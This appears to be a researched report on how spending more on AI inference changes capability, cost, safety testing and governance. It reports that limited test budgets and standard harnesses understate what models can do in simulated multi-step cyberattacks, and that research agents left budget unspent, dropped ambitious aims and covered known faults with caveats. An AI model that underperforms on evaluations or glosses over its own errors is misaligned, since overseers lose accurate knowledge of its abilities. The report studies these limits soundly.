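Epoch AI replied to Ord's work on inference costs in February 2026. It found his framing useful, but argued that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so a new capability would be expensive only at first.

Kidd estimates that inference costs fall tenfold per year, while Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 90 percent drop in the price of a unit of inference over 18 months, or about 4.6-fold per year. At these rates, a $3,000 task would cost $1 after between three and a half and just over five years.

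The price fell much faster on ARC-AGI. By July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 percent in ARC Prize's tests at $0.52 per puzzle. O3's large run had cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle, and extrapolating from o3's own results put the price of a 98 percent score at almost $300,000. Cheaper computing can't explain a drop of that size in 19 months, so most of it must come from better models. The comparison probably exaggerates how fast prices fall in general, because developers had plenty of time to train on puzzles of this kind. Even so, it shows that extending one model's inference curve is a misleading way to estimate the future price of a task.

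Users still keep spending more, because they move on to harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If that figure also describes the median researcher, eight hours of agent work costs about $420, or $53 an hour, which is in the range of skilled pay.

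This counts against the claim that cost will keep superhuman work rare, though it doesn't mean that an agent can replace a skilled worker at the same price. An hour of an agent's time may achieve less or more than an hour of a person's, and agents still fail at many tasks. High prices seem to delay wide use of a capability by a year or a few years, but someone who needs only one answer doesn't have to wait.

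### What a small test budget can miss

Safety testing becomes harder when ability depends on spending. A developer or government institute usually tests a model before release with limited time and money, while users may later give it much more of both. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of carrying out some dangerous task on each attempt. A test with 100 attempts has a 61 percent chance of seeing no success at all. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one. For computer break-ins, the attacker doesn't even need a separate verifier, because it is obvious when an attack has worked. (Failed attempts may alert the defenders, which tests rarely take into account.)

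In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how the token budget affects performance. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the institute saw no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain.

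Better models made a larger difference than bigger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the model and the token budget, and a trend measured at a fixed budget will understate what well-funded users can do.

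Performance also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its working memory. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

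ARC Prize uses the 62.7 percent figure to compare the model with others, because all of them use the same harness. The higher figure is more relevant to a safety assessment, since it is closer to what the model can do when set up well. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of extra inference alone, because better memory may let a model use a long run productively instead of losing track of what it has learned.

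A model may not use all of a generous budget. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave two agents thousands of dollars of credit and encouraged them to spend it. Both stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of the credit left. Testers who want to know a model's limits therefore have to check how much of its budget it spent.

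### Consequences for governance

Several laws single out powerful models by the computation used to train them. Parts of the EU's AI Act apply above $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and a California law uses $10^{26}$. Ord points out that a model below such a threshold may match one above it by using more inference. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ by using 10,000 times more inference. This fits the rate he cites, under which that much extra inference is worth between 81 and 10,000 times more training. But gains often level off near a 10,000-fold increase, so this probably won't work for most models and tasks.

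Ord doesn't recommend giving up the thresholds, because the models with the most training also benefit from inference and are still likely to be the most capable. He suggests that regulators also test what models can do when given large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account. EU law, unlike the California law, would also let regulators classify a model by its capabilities.

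Expensive inference could make the arrival of a powerful model less abrupt. A company can run a model on the same chips it used to train it, and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated that the computation used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year. Kidd thought leading models might cost about 1,000 times more to run than expected. Until the price came down, that would leave several hundred thousand copies, still a very large workforce but much less likely to overwhelm everyone else by numbers alone.

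Kidd and Ord differ somewhat on theft. Kidd expects models that rely on inference to have fewer weights, which makes them easier to copy out of a data centre. He is less worried about what thieves could do with them, because terrorists would struggle to pay for enough inference. Ord agrees that theft becomes less attractive to anyone who wants to run a model on a large scale, but warns that someone who needs only a few answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, can afford to spend heavily on each one. Ord's worry seems better founded for this kind of misuse. Even at $3,000 each, a hundred questions would cost $300,000, and more models would be capable of answering them.

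Similar reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord wrote that inference scaling would lower their importance. By October he had softened this to "somewhat lower".

More expensive inference would also make access to AI depend more on wealth. Ord told 80,000 Hours that until recently everyone had access to the same AI, regardless of wealth. OpenAI then introduced a tier at ten times the price for the versions that use the most inference. Monitoring would also become harder, because a company can spread inference over many small data centres, while a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place.

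These effects depend on companies using the extra inference to serve customers. They may instead use it to produce training data, as Branwen expected, and Ord thinks this could speed up progress while hiding it from outsiders. OpenAI's ten mathematical results fit that concern, since they came from an internal version of Astra before the company had released the model. In the EU, the rules for the most capable models apply only once a company puts a model on the market. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. OpenAI has since called for mandatory reporting of signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

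In January 2025, Kidd judged that the shift to inference was slightly good for safety overall. His judgement depended on readable reasoning, high running costs and training that rewarded sound steps. He has since dropped the point about training, and falling prices have weakened the point about running costs.

### Where answers are hard to check

Ord expects extra inference to help most on problems with objectively verifiable solutions, as in mathematics and programming. Results on FrontierScience, a set of problems in physics, chemistry and biology, fit this expectation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, which is no longer a leading model, scored 77 percent on the olympiad-style questions but only 25 percent on the research tasks. The research tasks may simply be harder, so the gap shows that performance is uneven but doesn't fully explain why.

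The broadest evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own researchers. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rates differed widely by kind of task:

| Kind of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
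| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code that serves a model, even though such code either works or fails and engineers can measure its speed. They did best at watching training runs, so ease of checking doesn't explain this ranking well. Broader categories show a similar pattern, with 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Perhaps many of the successful tasks are short, while changes to a large system can go wrong in ways that no single test reveals.

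The rise since March is also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise without any better model if researchers learned to delegate what agents do well, but it would understate the improvement if they handed over harder work.

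Agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. This is consistent with a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A standard S-shaped curve drawn through OpenAI's two October figures also reaches 80 percent at around 16 minutes, although Naam had adjusted his estimate upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

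Benchmarks give much longer times. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates them by how long their tasks would take a person. By early 2026, its chart showed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with an 80 percent success rate on four-hour tasks. Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates are now 33 times OpenAI's real task length and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

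Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a likely reason for the rest. Benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, the task may be unclear, the goal can change along the way, and people may disagree on whether the job was done well. Sampling and checking also help least under these conditions.

Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the researchers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course again. The agents also ran automated reviews of their own work and found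 many of the faults that the researchers later raised, but they responded by adding caveats instead of looking for a better approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Still, a larger budget alone wouldn't fix this kind of failure, because the agents had money and time left and had correctly identified many of their mistakes, but didn't act on what they had found. In DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, the procedure around the model made it revise its proofs for up to 16 rounds.

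AI research may be easier to automate than other open-ended work. thezvi argues that much of it is checkable, because someone who makes a program faster can measure the improvement. Choosing what to try is harder to score. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November 2026, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.
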